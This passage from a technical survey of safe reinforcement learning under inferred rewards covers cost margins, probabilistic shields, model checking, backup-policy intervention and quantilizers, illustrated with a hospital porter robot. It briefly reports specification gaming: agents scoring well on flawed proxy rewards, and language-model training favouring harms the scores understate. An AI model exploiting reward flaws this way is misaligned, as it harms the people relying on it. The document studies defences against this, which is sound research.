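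Long tasks with tight limits need very accurate estimates. If the limit for a whole task is 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.0001 per step requires a margin as large as the limit.

### What the margin costs

Let $\pi^*$ be the best safe policy and $\bar\pi$ a strictly safe one, with gap $g$. At the start of each task, the robot follows $\bar\pi$ with probability $\kappa/g$ and $\pi^*$ otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is at most

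$$\Big(1-\frac{\kappa}{g}\Big)\xi+\frac{\kappa}{g}(\xi-g)=\xi-\kappa,$$

so it meets the stricter limit. The best policy under that limit does at least as well as the mixture, so the return lost is at most

$$\kappa\,\frac{J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi)}{g}.$$

The fraction is the upper bound on the constraint's multiplier $\lambda^*$ from the first section. Since the best return is a concave function of the limit, the loss is also at least $\lambda^*\kappa$. In the corridor, both bounds equal 0.2, the return the robot loses if the true limit falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

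This calculation treats the cost as known and only changes the limit. A robot that plans with an estimate may lose up to twice as much, because the estimate can be too high. A policy is certain to pass the stricter test only if its true cost is at most $\xi-2\kappa$, so the loss is at most $2\kappa$ times the same fraction, provided that $g\ge2\kappa$. If $g$ is smaller, the planner may find no policy that passes. For example, if the estimates were 0.2 too high on both routes, the long way would appear to cost 0.2, and no policy would meet the stricter limit of 0.1 even though the long way is harmless.

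The argument fails without a strictly safe policy to mix in. If the hospital forbids all disturbance, the limit is zero, and a margin of 0.2 would require a cost of −0.2. The robot then needs at least one course of action whose cost is known exactly, such as the long way in the last row of the table.

### Keeping the two errors apart

If the robot knows the cost function exactly, errors in the reward can only reduce its return, because it chooses among policies that are all safe. A reward error of $\varepsilon_r$ per step lowers its return by at most $2\varepsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$ relative to the best safe policy. An earlier section showed that an error of 0.25 per route could send a robot through the ward on every trip when a single inferred reward also included the penalty for harm. With a separate limit, the same error in the task reward does not change the robot's behaviour. The short corridor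 appears to be worth 0.75 and the long way 0.25, so the robot still prefers the short corridor, and the limit restricts it to using that route on 30 per cent of trips. A larger error could make it always go the long way, which would reduce its task reward by 0.3 but harm nobody.

When the robot has to estimate both functions, the bounds add up. With a margin of $\kappa$ and $g\ge2\kappa$, the regret against the best safe policy is at most

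$$\frac{2\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}+2\kappa\,\frac{J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi)}{g},$$

and the violation is still zero. The separation is incomplete if the cost comes from ICRL, because a mistake in the reward that ICRL takes as known becomes a mistake in $\hat c$, and the margin has to cover it.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A robot that learns by acting can shrink its margin as it gathers data. Suppose that the cost of a short trip varies between 0 and 2, with a mean of 1. At first the robot has to assume the worst, 2, and may take the short corridor on 15 per cent of trips. After 100 short trips with an average cost of 1, a 95 per cent Hoeffding bound on the mean is about 1.24, and the share rises to 24 per cent. After 10,000 it is 29 per cent. (A robot that updates its bound after every trip needs a slightly wider one.)

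Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, extend this to tasks with many steps where the robot knows neither the rewards nor the costs nor the dynamics. It acts for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, and the limit applies to the expected total cost of each episode. In place of the average observed cost $\hat c$, it plans with

$$\hat c(s,a)+(1+H|S|)\,\beta(s,a),\qquad \beta(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(16|S|^2|A|HK/\delta)}{N(s,a)}},$$

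where $N(s,a)$ counts how often it has tried action $a$ in state $s$ at that step of an episode. One $\beta$ covers the error in the cost itself. The other $H|S|$ cover the dynamics, because the probability of each of the $|S|$ possible next states may be off by $\beta$, and the cost from there on is at most $H$. Adding up these allowances along a trajectory shows that the pessimistic estimate is at least the true expected cost for every policy. Any policy that passes under the estimate is therefore safe.

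Pessimism alone could leave the robot repeating what it already knows, so it also adds a bonus to the reward of actions it has rarely tried, as long as they fit within the pessimistic limit. The bonus is larger than uncertainty about the reward alone would justify, because pessimism about cost may rule out the best safe policy for a while. The proof uses a mixture of that policy and a known strictly safe one, with enough weight on the safe one to meet the pessimistic limit. The extra bonus makes up for the return that the mixture loses.

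The robot first follows the strictly safe policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the true cost and the limit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no episode exceeds the limit, and total regret over $K$ episodes grows like $\sqrt K/g$, so the average regret per episode goes to zero. In earlier algorithms, including the one in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration*, the bound on total violation also grew like $\sqrt K$.

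If the robot knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and what its cost is, Liu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that total violation stays below a bound that doesn't depend on the number of episodes $K$. Their second algorithm is optimistic about cost too, and relies on a separate margin that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$. Over $K$ episodes, the errors caused by optimism and the margins both add up to order $\sqrt K$, but the constants are chosen so that the margins outweigh the errors.

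That bound can be enormous. The analysis starts from the episode at which the margin falls to half the safety gap. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, a gap of 1 and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 170 billion episodes to reach that point. The total also lets episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it, so a robot that alternates between costs of 0 and 0.6 under a limit of 0.3 has a total violation of zero.

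### Limits on every step

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, rule out this kind of offsetting. They give each state a cost and add up the excess over the limit at every step, counting steps below the limit as zero. If the ward is a state with cost 1 and the limit is 0.3, each visit adds a violation of 0.7, however many quiet trips come before it. The only acceptable policy is then to go the long way every time.

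With a limit of this kind, the robot only has to judge correctly whether each state's cost is above or below it, so estimating the ward's cost at 0.8 instead of 1 does no harm. An error of 0.2 matters only for states whose cost is within 0.2 of the limit.

The robot also has to avoid states from which it can't be sure of staying safe. Like Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, theirs finds these by working backwards, but it also rules out actions that only might lead to an unsafe state. The robot begins without knowing any safe action and treats everything as safe until its data show otherwise, so it makes mistakes early on. Over $T$ steps in total, its violation grows like $\sqrt{|S|T}$. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the violation is instead bounded by a constant. Part of that constant, of order $|S|^2|A|H^2$, comes from transitions the robot hasn't seen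 before. Each combination of state, action and next state can be new only once at each step of the episode, and each new one can cause violations for at most the rest of that episode. With the same 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this part is of order 40,000.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible. Any algorithm that keeps its regret reasonably low on every problem must incur a violation of order $\sqrt{|S|T}$ on at least one of them. Liu and colleagues' first algorithm avoids violations for the kind of limit it handles because it is given a strictly safe policy at the start.

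A second algorithm in the same paper suits inferred rewards well because it explores without any reward. Afterwards, it can take any reward function and produce a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's and whose expected violation is at most $\varepsilon$. An error in a reward inferred later therefore cannot raise the expected violation above $\varepsilon$. The number of episodes needed grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the robot still makes mistakes while it explores.

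### Uncertain dynamics

A flat margin can also cover errors in the dynamics, but it has to be much larger. Suppose that costs lie between 0 and 1, and that at every step up to a fraction $\rho$ of the probability may go to different next states than the robot predicts. Each such shift can change the remaining cost by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and shifts can happen at every step, so the margin is

$$\kappa=\frac{\gamma\rho}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

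With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=0.01$ this is 0.9, where the highest possible cost is 10. With $\rho=0.1$ it is 9, which leaves almost nothing.

A robust CMDP replaces the flat margin with a worst-case test. The planner considers every transition model within a given distance of a nominal one, and each policy must meet the limit under the model that is worst for that policy. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, show that the best policy may then need memory. In their example, the agent first receives either one unit of reward or one unit of safety credit at random, then chooses which of the two to collect next. It must end up with at least one unit of credit on average. An agent that remembers what it received can choose the other, so it always finishes with one of each.

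If the initial probability of 1/2 may shift by 0.1 either way, an agent without memory has to choose the credit with probability 0.6, in case it receives credit by chance only 40 per cent of the time. Its reward is lowest if it receives reward by chance only 40 per cent of the time, and it then averages 0.8 instead of 1. The worst case for credit and the worst case for reward are different models. This is also why strong duality fails for robust CMDPs, and without strong duality the earlier bound that converts regret into violation fails too.

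Their algorithm therefore adds the remaining safety budget to the state and plans backwards from the last step. It needs a simulator that can sample from any state and action. For two of the three distance measures they study, about $|S||A|H^5/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to keep both the loss of return and the violation below $\varepsilon$. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, that is 4 million samples before constants and logarithms. The policy met the limit throughout training in a test where a swimmer moves between six islands, and mostly met it on a second, randomly generated problem.

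The algorithm loosens the planning limit so that estimation errors cannot exclude the best safe policy, which is why a violation of up to $\varepsilon$ remains. A designer who wants no violation could tighten the limit by $\varepsilon$ before running the algorithm, if some policy is strictly safe under all the models. The mixing argument still bounds how much return this loses, even without strong duality, because the worst-case cost of a mixture is at most the average of its policies' worst-case costs, and its worst-case return is at least the average of their worst-case returns.

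A fixed set of models doesn't describe people who react to the robot. In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) give the example of a car merging into a busy lane, where an aggressive move may provoke another driver to block it. They model the other drivers as an adversary whose actions help determine the next state. The adversary that most reduces the reward may differ from the one that does most to break the limit, so they use the one-sided penalty described earlier instead of a Lagrangian.

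They prove that average regret and average violation go to zero, without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones. However, the bounds contain a factor $C^H$, where $C$ measures how fast small differences between states can grow and $H$ is the number of steps. For $C=2$ and 20 steps, this factor is about a million. Their agent is also optimistic about safety, unlike Liu and colleagues' first algorithm, so they expect violations during learning and leave zero violation to future work. In simulations of balancing a pole and a pendulum under disturbance, the agent kept its cost within the limit, while a version without the constraint persistently exceeded it. This confirms that the penalty works, but they set its weight by hand (30 for the pole and 50 for the pendulum), and the theorem gives no method for choosing it for a particular task.

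### An upper bound on a learned cost

Language models need a different approach, because no one can list their states or count visits to them. Chittepu and colleagues instead treat each answer to a prompt as a single action. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, both from human comparisons, and take the harm score as the cost $\hat c$. The final check on a trained language model uses $n$ prompts that played no part in choosing it. With $m$ for the average cost and $s$ for the standard deviation, the model passes if

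$$m+\frac{t\,s}{\sqrt n}\ \le\ \xi,$$

where $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for $\delta=0.1$. The proof is short. For the procedure to return a model whose true average is above $\xi$, the upper bound must be below the true average, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This requires the sample average to be roughly normal and future prompts to resemble the test prompts. Hoeffding's inequality would remove the first condition if the scores are bounded.

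With 4,000 test prompts, the check demands a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. The margin during training is far larger, since the model may come to suit its training prompts. There, Chittepu and colleagues multiply the standard deviation by

$$\frac{4t_B}{\sqrt B}+\frac{2t_n}{\sqrt n},$$

where $B$ is the batch size and the $t$'s are the corresponding quantiles. For a batch of 32 responses, the number each processor handled, this comes to 0.97 standard deviations. They chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. A poor choice would make the language model fail the final check more often, or be less helpful, but would not affect the guarantee.

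In the 30 runs described earlier, every candidate passed the check, so the experiment never showed the check rejecting an unsafe model. Another test, on a model with 3 billion parameters, compared the method with Safe RLHF, which imposes the same kind of limit without a margin. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7 on the harm score, but only the model trained with the margin met limits of −9 and −12. There was only one run for each limit.

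The margin didn't seem to make the models less helpful. On 100 new prompts, an AI judge rated the 3-billion-parameter model's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55 per cent of the time, and Safe RLHF's more helpful 30 per cent of the time. For harmlessness, it preferred the 3-billion-parameter model's answers 46 per cent of the time and Safe RLHF's 29 per cent. A stricter limit can't raise the best achievable reward, so the gain in helpfulness probably comes from how training went, not from the margin.

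Neither margin covers errors in the harm scores. If the scores are too low by 1 on average, the limit has to be stricter by a further 1, and more test prompts won't reduce that amount. To estimate this error, people would have to judge a sample of the trained model's own responses. Training favours responses whose harm the scores understate, so a sample from an older model could miss the error, just as the careful porter's trips did.

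## Enforcing known safety rules on an inferred reward

Sometimes the safety constraint is already known and doesn't have to be learned. A hospital can give a porter robot the rule that it must not run into patients, even if the hospital can't write down a reward for doing the job well. The robot then infers only the task reward, and a separate mechanism enforces the rule. The resulting guarantees hold however wrong the inferred reward is, but they require a model of how the environment behaves.

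Suppose each trip through the short corridor carries a 1 per cent chance of hitting a patient and the long route carries none. The robot makes ten trips a day, and the probability of any collision that day may not exceed 5 per cent. Taking the short corridor on all ten trips gives a probability of $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6 per cent. Taking it on five gives 4.9 per cent, so the robot may use it at most five times a day.

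### Checking a policy against a written rule

Probabilistic model checking calculates such probabilities for any policy in a known environment. Let $x_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe. Otherwise $x_0(s)=0$, and for a deterministic policy $\pi$

$$x_k(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,x_{k-1}(s').$$

Repeating this $t$ times gives the exact probability for $t$ steps. Such rules are usually written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), where "at most $p$ within $t$ steps" is $P_{\le p}[\text{true}\ U^{\le t}\ \text{unsafe}]$ and $U$ means "until". $U$ can also express rules about order, such as staying out of the ward until a nurse has opened the door.

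The calculation covers every possible trajectory, so it has no sampling error. A robot can therefore test any number of policies without weakening the result, which is not true of the sample-based checks in earlier sections.

### Learning from counterexamples

Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, build this check into apprenticeship learning, which infers reward weights while looking for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. Their algorithm (CEGAL) starts with a policy that is known to be safe, even if it is useless, such as standing still. It also learns a first policy from the demonstrations alone, and then repeats three steps:

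1. Run the model checker on the latest policy. If the policy passes, add it to the set of safe candidates, and stop if its feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's.
2. If the policy fails, extract a counterexample, which is a smallest set of unsafe trajectories whose probabilities add up to more than $p$. For a robot that always goes short, this set has six members: a collision on the first trip, on the second, and so on up to the sixth.
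3. Find new reward weights and compute the best policy for them.

The new weights $w$, of length at most 1, solve

$$\max_w\ \min_{\pi,\pi',x}\ w^\top\big[k\,(f(E)-f(\pi))+(1-k)\,(f(\pi')-f(x))\big],$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ range over the safe candidates and $x$ over the counterexamples. The first term favours behaving like the expert, and the second favours staying away from the failures. With $k=1$ this is ordinary apprenticeship learning. After a failure the algorithm lowers $k$ towards a lower limit, which starts at 0. After a success the current $k$ becomes the new lower limit and $k$ returns to 1. If $k$ comes within $\sigma$ of the lower limit and the policy still fails, the algorithm returns the safe candidate closest to the expert.

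Their Theorem 1 guarantees that the result is always safe, because the algorithm can only return policies that have passed the check. The counterexamples help the search but aren't needed for the proof, so any method that discards failing policies has the same guarantee. The theorem also guarantees that the result is at least as close to the expert as the starting policy is, which is a weak guarantee if the starting policy stands still.

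The algorithm also terminates. In Zhou and Li's experiments, each failure halved the distance between $k$ and its lower limit, and $\sigma$ was $10^{-5}$, so a run of failures ends after 17 halvings. Each success raises this lower limit by at least $\sigma/2$, which allows up to 200,000 successes, but the experiments stopped after 50 rounds.

In one experiment, an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid where one move in five is random. The expert's policy has a 24.6 per cent chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but none of the 10,000 demonstrations entered one, so they must have been selected from the safe runs. Plain apprenticeship learning inferred a reward that treated unsafe cells like their neighbours, and its policy had an 82.6 per cent chance of entering one. CEGAL's policy had a 19.0 per cent chance when the limit was 20 per cent, and a 4.2 per cent chance when the limit was 5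 per cent.

Another test was to balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, without a tilt of 20 degrees or more to the side on which the cart is off centre:

| Policy | Probability of breaking the rule | Average steps balanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain apprenticeship learning | 49.1% | 165 |
| CEGAL, limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| CEGAL, limit 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| CEGAL, limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
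| CEGAL, limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 |

The policy for the 10 per cent limit is safer and better than the one for 20 per cent, so the search doesn't find the best safe policy. In a third task, a car had to climb out of a valley within 66 steps while obeying speed limits near the edges. It took 55 steps with a limit of 50 per cent and 64 with a limit of 30 per cent, and never got out with a limit of 20 per cent. For both of these tasks, Zhou and Li built the transition model from sampled data. The probabilities apply to that model, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is.

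### Blocking actions

CEGAL checks finished policies, but a robot that learns by trial and error also needs protection while it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the shield for this purpose. One type of shield gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step. Another lets the learner choose and replaces any unsafe choice.

Their example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The learner tries to save energy, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. At 94 litres, opening the valve could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres.

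To build a shield, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the rule as a game against the environment, which may do anything a coarse model permits. They compute the set of states from which the robot can obey the rule forever, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the robot in this set. Every state in the set has at least one such action, so by induction the robot never leaves the set unless the environment does something the model ruled out.

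This also solves the problem of the car that learned its constraint on a dry road and then drove on ice. A car that has the rule itself, "don't hit the wall", can recompute its stopping distance for ice.

The shield usually has to stay on after training. If it replaces unsafe choices during training and the learner receives the reward for the replacement, training doesn't discourage the unsafe choices.

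### Sharing out a permitted risk

A shield of this kind blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely, so it would block every trip through the short corridor. Common probabilistic shields instead block an action if it raises the risk too much in a single step. In the corridor, such a shield allows either every short trip or none, because each trip adds the same 1 per cent risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a power-management task with limits of 1, 5 and 20 per cent. A reward-seeking agent had a 47.9 per cent risk of failure with or without the shield.

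They also prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can guarantee safety without interfering with some safe policy. Suppose the limit is 50 per cent and a coin toss sends the robot to one of two wards, each with an action that is certain to cause harm. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one ward is safe, but one that takes it in both is not. The shield observes only the ward the robot enters. If it allows the action in both wards, it isn't safe, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a safe policy.

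One solution is to make the robot commit in advance. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a risk budget $y$ to the state, which starts at the limit $p$. With each choice of action probabilities $\pi(a)$, the robot also assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state, subject to

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\ \le\ y.$$

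The budget at each state must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, so an unsafe state always has a budget of 1. The expected budget never rises, so it is never more than $p$. It is also at least the probability of having reached an unsafe state, because the budget there is 1. That probability is therefore at most $p$.

In the hospital, if the robot starts with a budget of 5 per cent and goes the short way once without anything going wrong, it has $(0.05-0.01)/0.99$, or 4.04 per cent, left. After five such trips it has 0.1 per cent left and has to go the long way, or go the short way with a probability of about 0.1. It can save the budget for the trips where the short way is worth most.

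### When the probabilities are uncertain

This assumes that the robot knows the 1 per cent collision risk of a short trip. If it has to estimate that risk from 100 test trips, there is a 37 per cent chance that it sees no collisions. A shield that relied on an estimate of zero would allow ten short trips a day, at a true daily collision risk of 9.6 per cent.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with a confidence interval. The expected next budget must stay within $y$ even for the worst probabilities in the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield allows is safe in the real environment. With a 95 per cent interval for the collision probability, the shield would work out as follows:

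| Test trips | Collisions seen | Upper end of interval | Short trips certain to be allowed per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 3.6% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8% | 2 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 1.15% | 4 |

A larger environment has more transitions, and each one needs its own interval. The intervals' error probabilities add up, so each interval has to be wider. The paper also proves that, under some further conditions, the loss of return shrinks as the intervals narrow.

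Data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible, because it may just be rare. The method therefore must be given either the set of transitions that exist or the smallest probability any of them can have. In experiments on six small environments, including versions of Pacman, the robust shields met the required safety level, while shields based on point estimates often fell short when the sample was small or moderate. In one Pacman environment, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no robust shield existed.

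The samples came from a simulator. Without one, measuring the probability of a collision means risking real collisions. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities while the agent explores, so they must decide when to recompute the shield. Heck and colleagues show that timing can matter even when the probabilities are known. Suppose a shield starts by blocking the harmful action in both wards and adds permissions as the robot asks for them. If it updates in the middle of a run, it can grant permission in whichever ward the robot has entered, because allowing the action in one ward alone stays within the limit. The robot then causes harm in every run, although each version of the shield is safe. Updating only between runs avoids this.

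### Overriding with a backup policy

A robot without a full model may still have a trusted backup policy, such as braking. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) estimate the risk $\bar Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ and then following the backup. The backup takes over if this risk is more than a threshold $\eta$ above the risk of following the backup immediately. A rule based on absolute risk would also intervene where even the backup is likely to fail, which would achieve nothing.

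For any policy, the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state with this mechanism on is at most

$$\bar Q_0+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\bar Q_0$ is the estimated risk of following the backup from the start, and $\sigma$ is the largest amount by which the estimate can be too low over a single step. The proof bounds how much the estimated risk of switching to the backup can rise at each step. It can rise by at most $\eta$ because of the threshold and at most $\sigma$ because of estimation error, and the discounted increases add up to the second term.

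On long tasks, the bound is useful only when $\sigma+\eta$ is very small. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a backup risk of 1 per cent, it guarantees a total risk of at most 5 per cent only if $\sigma+\eta\le0.0004$. At $\sigma+\eta=0.01$ the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, though an intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter bound of 0.505.

Wagener and colleagues also consider a robot that eventually works without the mechanism. During training, each intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1. If the learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in this modified task, its risk without the mechanism is at most the bound above plus $\varepsilon$. This guarantee depends on how well the robot has learned, but not on whether the reward is right. With rewards of up to 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, returns can reach 100, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 is hard to achieve.

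In tests with a simulated running robot, the method caused far fewer violations during training than three standard algorithms. Using a simple hand-written estimate of the risk, it caused no violations during training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the mechanism. Wagener and colleagues think this happened because the hand-written rule blocked every action in some states. The theorem requires at least one acceptable action in every state, because otherwise a policy can earn enough reward before the penalty to outweigh it.

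### What the guarantees depend on instead

Like a separate cost limit, a shield allows the same set of policies whatever the reward is, so no error in the reward can make the robot break the rule. The robot's designers can also replace the reward later without a new proof.

The transition model now carries much of the weight. If the true chance of a collision is 3 per cent instead of 1, five short trips carry a risk of 14 per cent. Some methods need less of a model but still depend on an estimate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics as it goes and proves a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, given a backup policy computed in advance. In *ProSh* (2025), the guarantee depends only on the accuracy of a learned estimate of the backup's risk, but the theory covers only deterministic environments.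 (A later section discusses harm estimates that allow for several rival theories.)

The robot also has to recognise unsafe states. If its bumper registers only half of all collisions, a short trip with a 1 per cent risk of collision appears to have a risk of 0.5 per cent. The shield then allows ten trips a day, and the daily risk of a collision is 9.6 per cent instead of the estimated 4.9. More test trips with the same bumper would make the robot more confident in its estimate without correcting the error.

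Finally, the rule has to cover everything that matters. The safest policy in Zhou and Li's pole experiment lets the pole fall over, because a large tilt breaks the rule only when the cart is off centre. A rule can also cover too short a period. If it limits the chance of a collision to 5 per cent per day, a robot that operates at that limit has a 79 per cent chance of at least one collision in 30 days. Where nobody can write the rule down, an inferred constraint can take its place, but any errors in it carry over to the guarantee.

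### What a wrong reward can still do

A robot with a wrong reward can take all the risk it is permitted without any benefit. If the reward wrongly favours short trips, the robot makes five a day and accepts a 4.9 per cent chance of hurting somebody, when it could have gone the long way at no risk. In Heck and colleagues' drone-delivery task, an agent that maximised only reward had a crash risk of 1.0, 5.0 and 20.0 per cent under limits of 1, 5 and 20 per cent. An agent trained to be cautious had a risk of 1.1 per cent under the 20 per cent limit. The limit should therefore be a risk that people would accept every time, since a reward-maximising agent may well take all the risk it allows.

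The reward also determines who bears the risk. The rule limits the chance of a collision but not where one could happen, so all five short trips may pass the same ward at its busiest hour.

The robot may still do its job badly, or cause harm that the rule doesn't mention. The earlier bound on lost return doesn't help if the reward leaves something out, because nobody then knows how large the error is. For example, a robot whose reward omits blocked doorways can avoid hitting anyone and still block a ward door all afternoon.

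## Limiting departure from a trusted policy

A shield enforces only the rules someone has written down. To limit other harms, a robot can stay close to a reference policy that people already trust, such as an experienced porter's. If the porter hardly ever blocks a ward door, a robot that behaves almost the same way will rarely block one either. If the difference between the two policies is measured suitably, limiting it bounds the increase in every kind of harm, including harms that the inferred reward leaves out.

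### Choosing from the best of ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the simplest version, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by inferred reward and samples from the top fraction $q$. With $q=0.1$, it picks at random from the highest-ranked tenth of what the reference policy would do.

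Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the reference policy and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Restricting the choice to a group with total probability $q$ multiplies the probability of each member by at most $1/q$, so $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The proof doesn't use the reward, and it holds for every cost function. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a program designed to make money on the stock market, with an objective that ignores whether it causes a crash. If one in a million ordinary trading strategies would cause a crash, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ causes one with probability at most one in 10,000.

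In the corridor example, suppose the trusted porter takes the short corridor on 10 per cent of trips, at an expected cost of 0.1. The limit of 0.3 then permits $q=1/3$. If the inferred reward favours the short corridor, the top third of the porter's trips includes all the short ones, and the robot goes short with probability $0.1/(1/3)=0.3$, which is the best safe policy. If the reward favours the long way, the robot never goes short, and no reward can raise the probability above 0.3. With this porter's data alone, the mixtures of demonstrated policies described earlier would make the robot go short with probability exactly 0.1. The quantilizer can allow more short trips because the porter's expected cost and the limit are known.

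No other policy with the same guarantee earns more inferred reward than a quantilizer. Suppose a policy took some action $a$ with probability above $D(a)/q$. If that action had a cost of 1 and all others had a cost of 0, the policy's expected cost would be more than $1/q$ times the expected cost under $D$, which would break the guarantee. The guarantee therefore caps the probability of each action at $D(a)/q$. Within these caps, a policy earns the most inferred reward by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as allowed, moving down the ranking until the probabilities sum to 1, as a quantilizer does.

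The robot doesn't have to know the reference policy's probabilities $D(a)$. If it draws $n$ actions from that policy and takes the best, it can choose an action $a$ only if $a$ is among the draws, which happens with probability at most $n\,D(a)$. Expected costs therefore rise by a factor of at most $n$.

### Hidden benefits

The guarantee holds only if costs cannot be negative. Suppose half of a porter's ordinary choices do hidden good worth 100 and the other half do hidden harm of 100, so the average cost is zero. The inferred reward doesn't distinguish the two halves, so a quantilizer with $q=1/2$ may keep only the harmful one. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses of quantilizers.

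Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out how much this matters. If the hidden part of the reward is at most $c$ for any action and averages at least $-k$ under the demonstrations, its average under the quantilizer is at least

$$-\frac{k+(1-q)\,c}{q}.$$

In the example this is $-100$, so the bound is tight. If the hidden part has no upper or lower limit, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee always comes from either pure imitation or pure maximisation.

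Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in 2019, using human demonstrations and deliberately flawed rewards, such as one that rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward instead of for moving. In all three tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning scored well on the flawed reward and badly on the true one. The quantilizers avoided this, but only the hopping robot with $q=0.01$ clearly beat plain imitation. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task the theorem covers. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, so they only approximated $Q$. The top 1 per cent of the 380 pinball demonstrations is fewer than four games.

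### Tasks with many steps

Suppose the robot makes ten trips a day and quantilises each one separately with $q=1/3$. Its expected cost triples, as it should. But if a harm occurs only when all ten trips go through the ward, the probability of that harm rises from one in ten billion to about six in a million, a factor of $3^{10}=59{,}049$.

The robot can instead quantilise whole days, sampling from the best third of the porter's days. Any harm is then at most three times as likely as it is with the porter, however the harm depends on the combination of trips. But the robot averages only 2.05 short trips a day, compared with 3 when it quantilises each trip.

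A planner can also cap the occupancy measure directly by requiring $\mu_\pi(s,a)\le\mu_0(s,a)/q$ for every state and action, where $\mu_0$ is the reference policy's occupancy measure. The constraint is linear, so planning remains a linear program. It protects against any harm that adds up over individual steps, but not against harm that depends on a particular combination of steps.

### Rewards that are right on average

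Quantilizers assume nothing about how good the inferred reward is. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) adds the assumption that the inferred reward $\hat R$ correlates with the true reward $R$ in the situations the reference policy encounters, and uses it to bound the true return.

We multiply occupancy measures, returns and costs by $1-\gamma$, so that the occupancy measure is a probability distribution and a return is an average reward per step. We then shift and scale the true and inferred rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy $\pi_0$, and call the results $Z$ and $\hat Z$, respectively. The theorem requires their correlation, $r=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\hat Z Z]$, to be positive.

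Now split the inferred reward into a part along the true reward and a remainder:

$$\hat Z=rZ+W.$$

Under the reference policy, $W$ has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$, and it is uncorrelated with $Z$. Under a new policy $\pi$ the mean of $W$ can be positive, in which case some of the apparent improvement is spurious. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[W]=\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{\mu_0}\,W\cdot\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\mu_0}}\ \le\ \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_0)^2}{\mu_0}.$$

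The sum on the right is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Subtracting the spurious part and dividing by $r$ gives the theorem:

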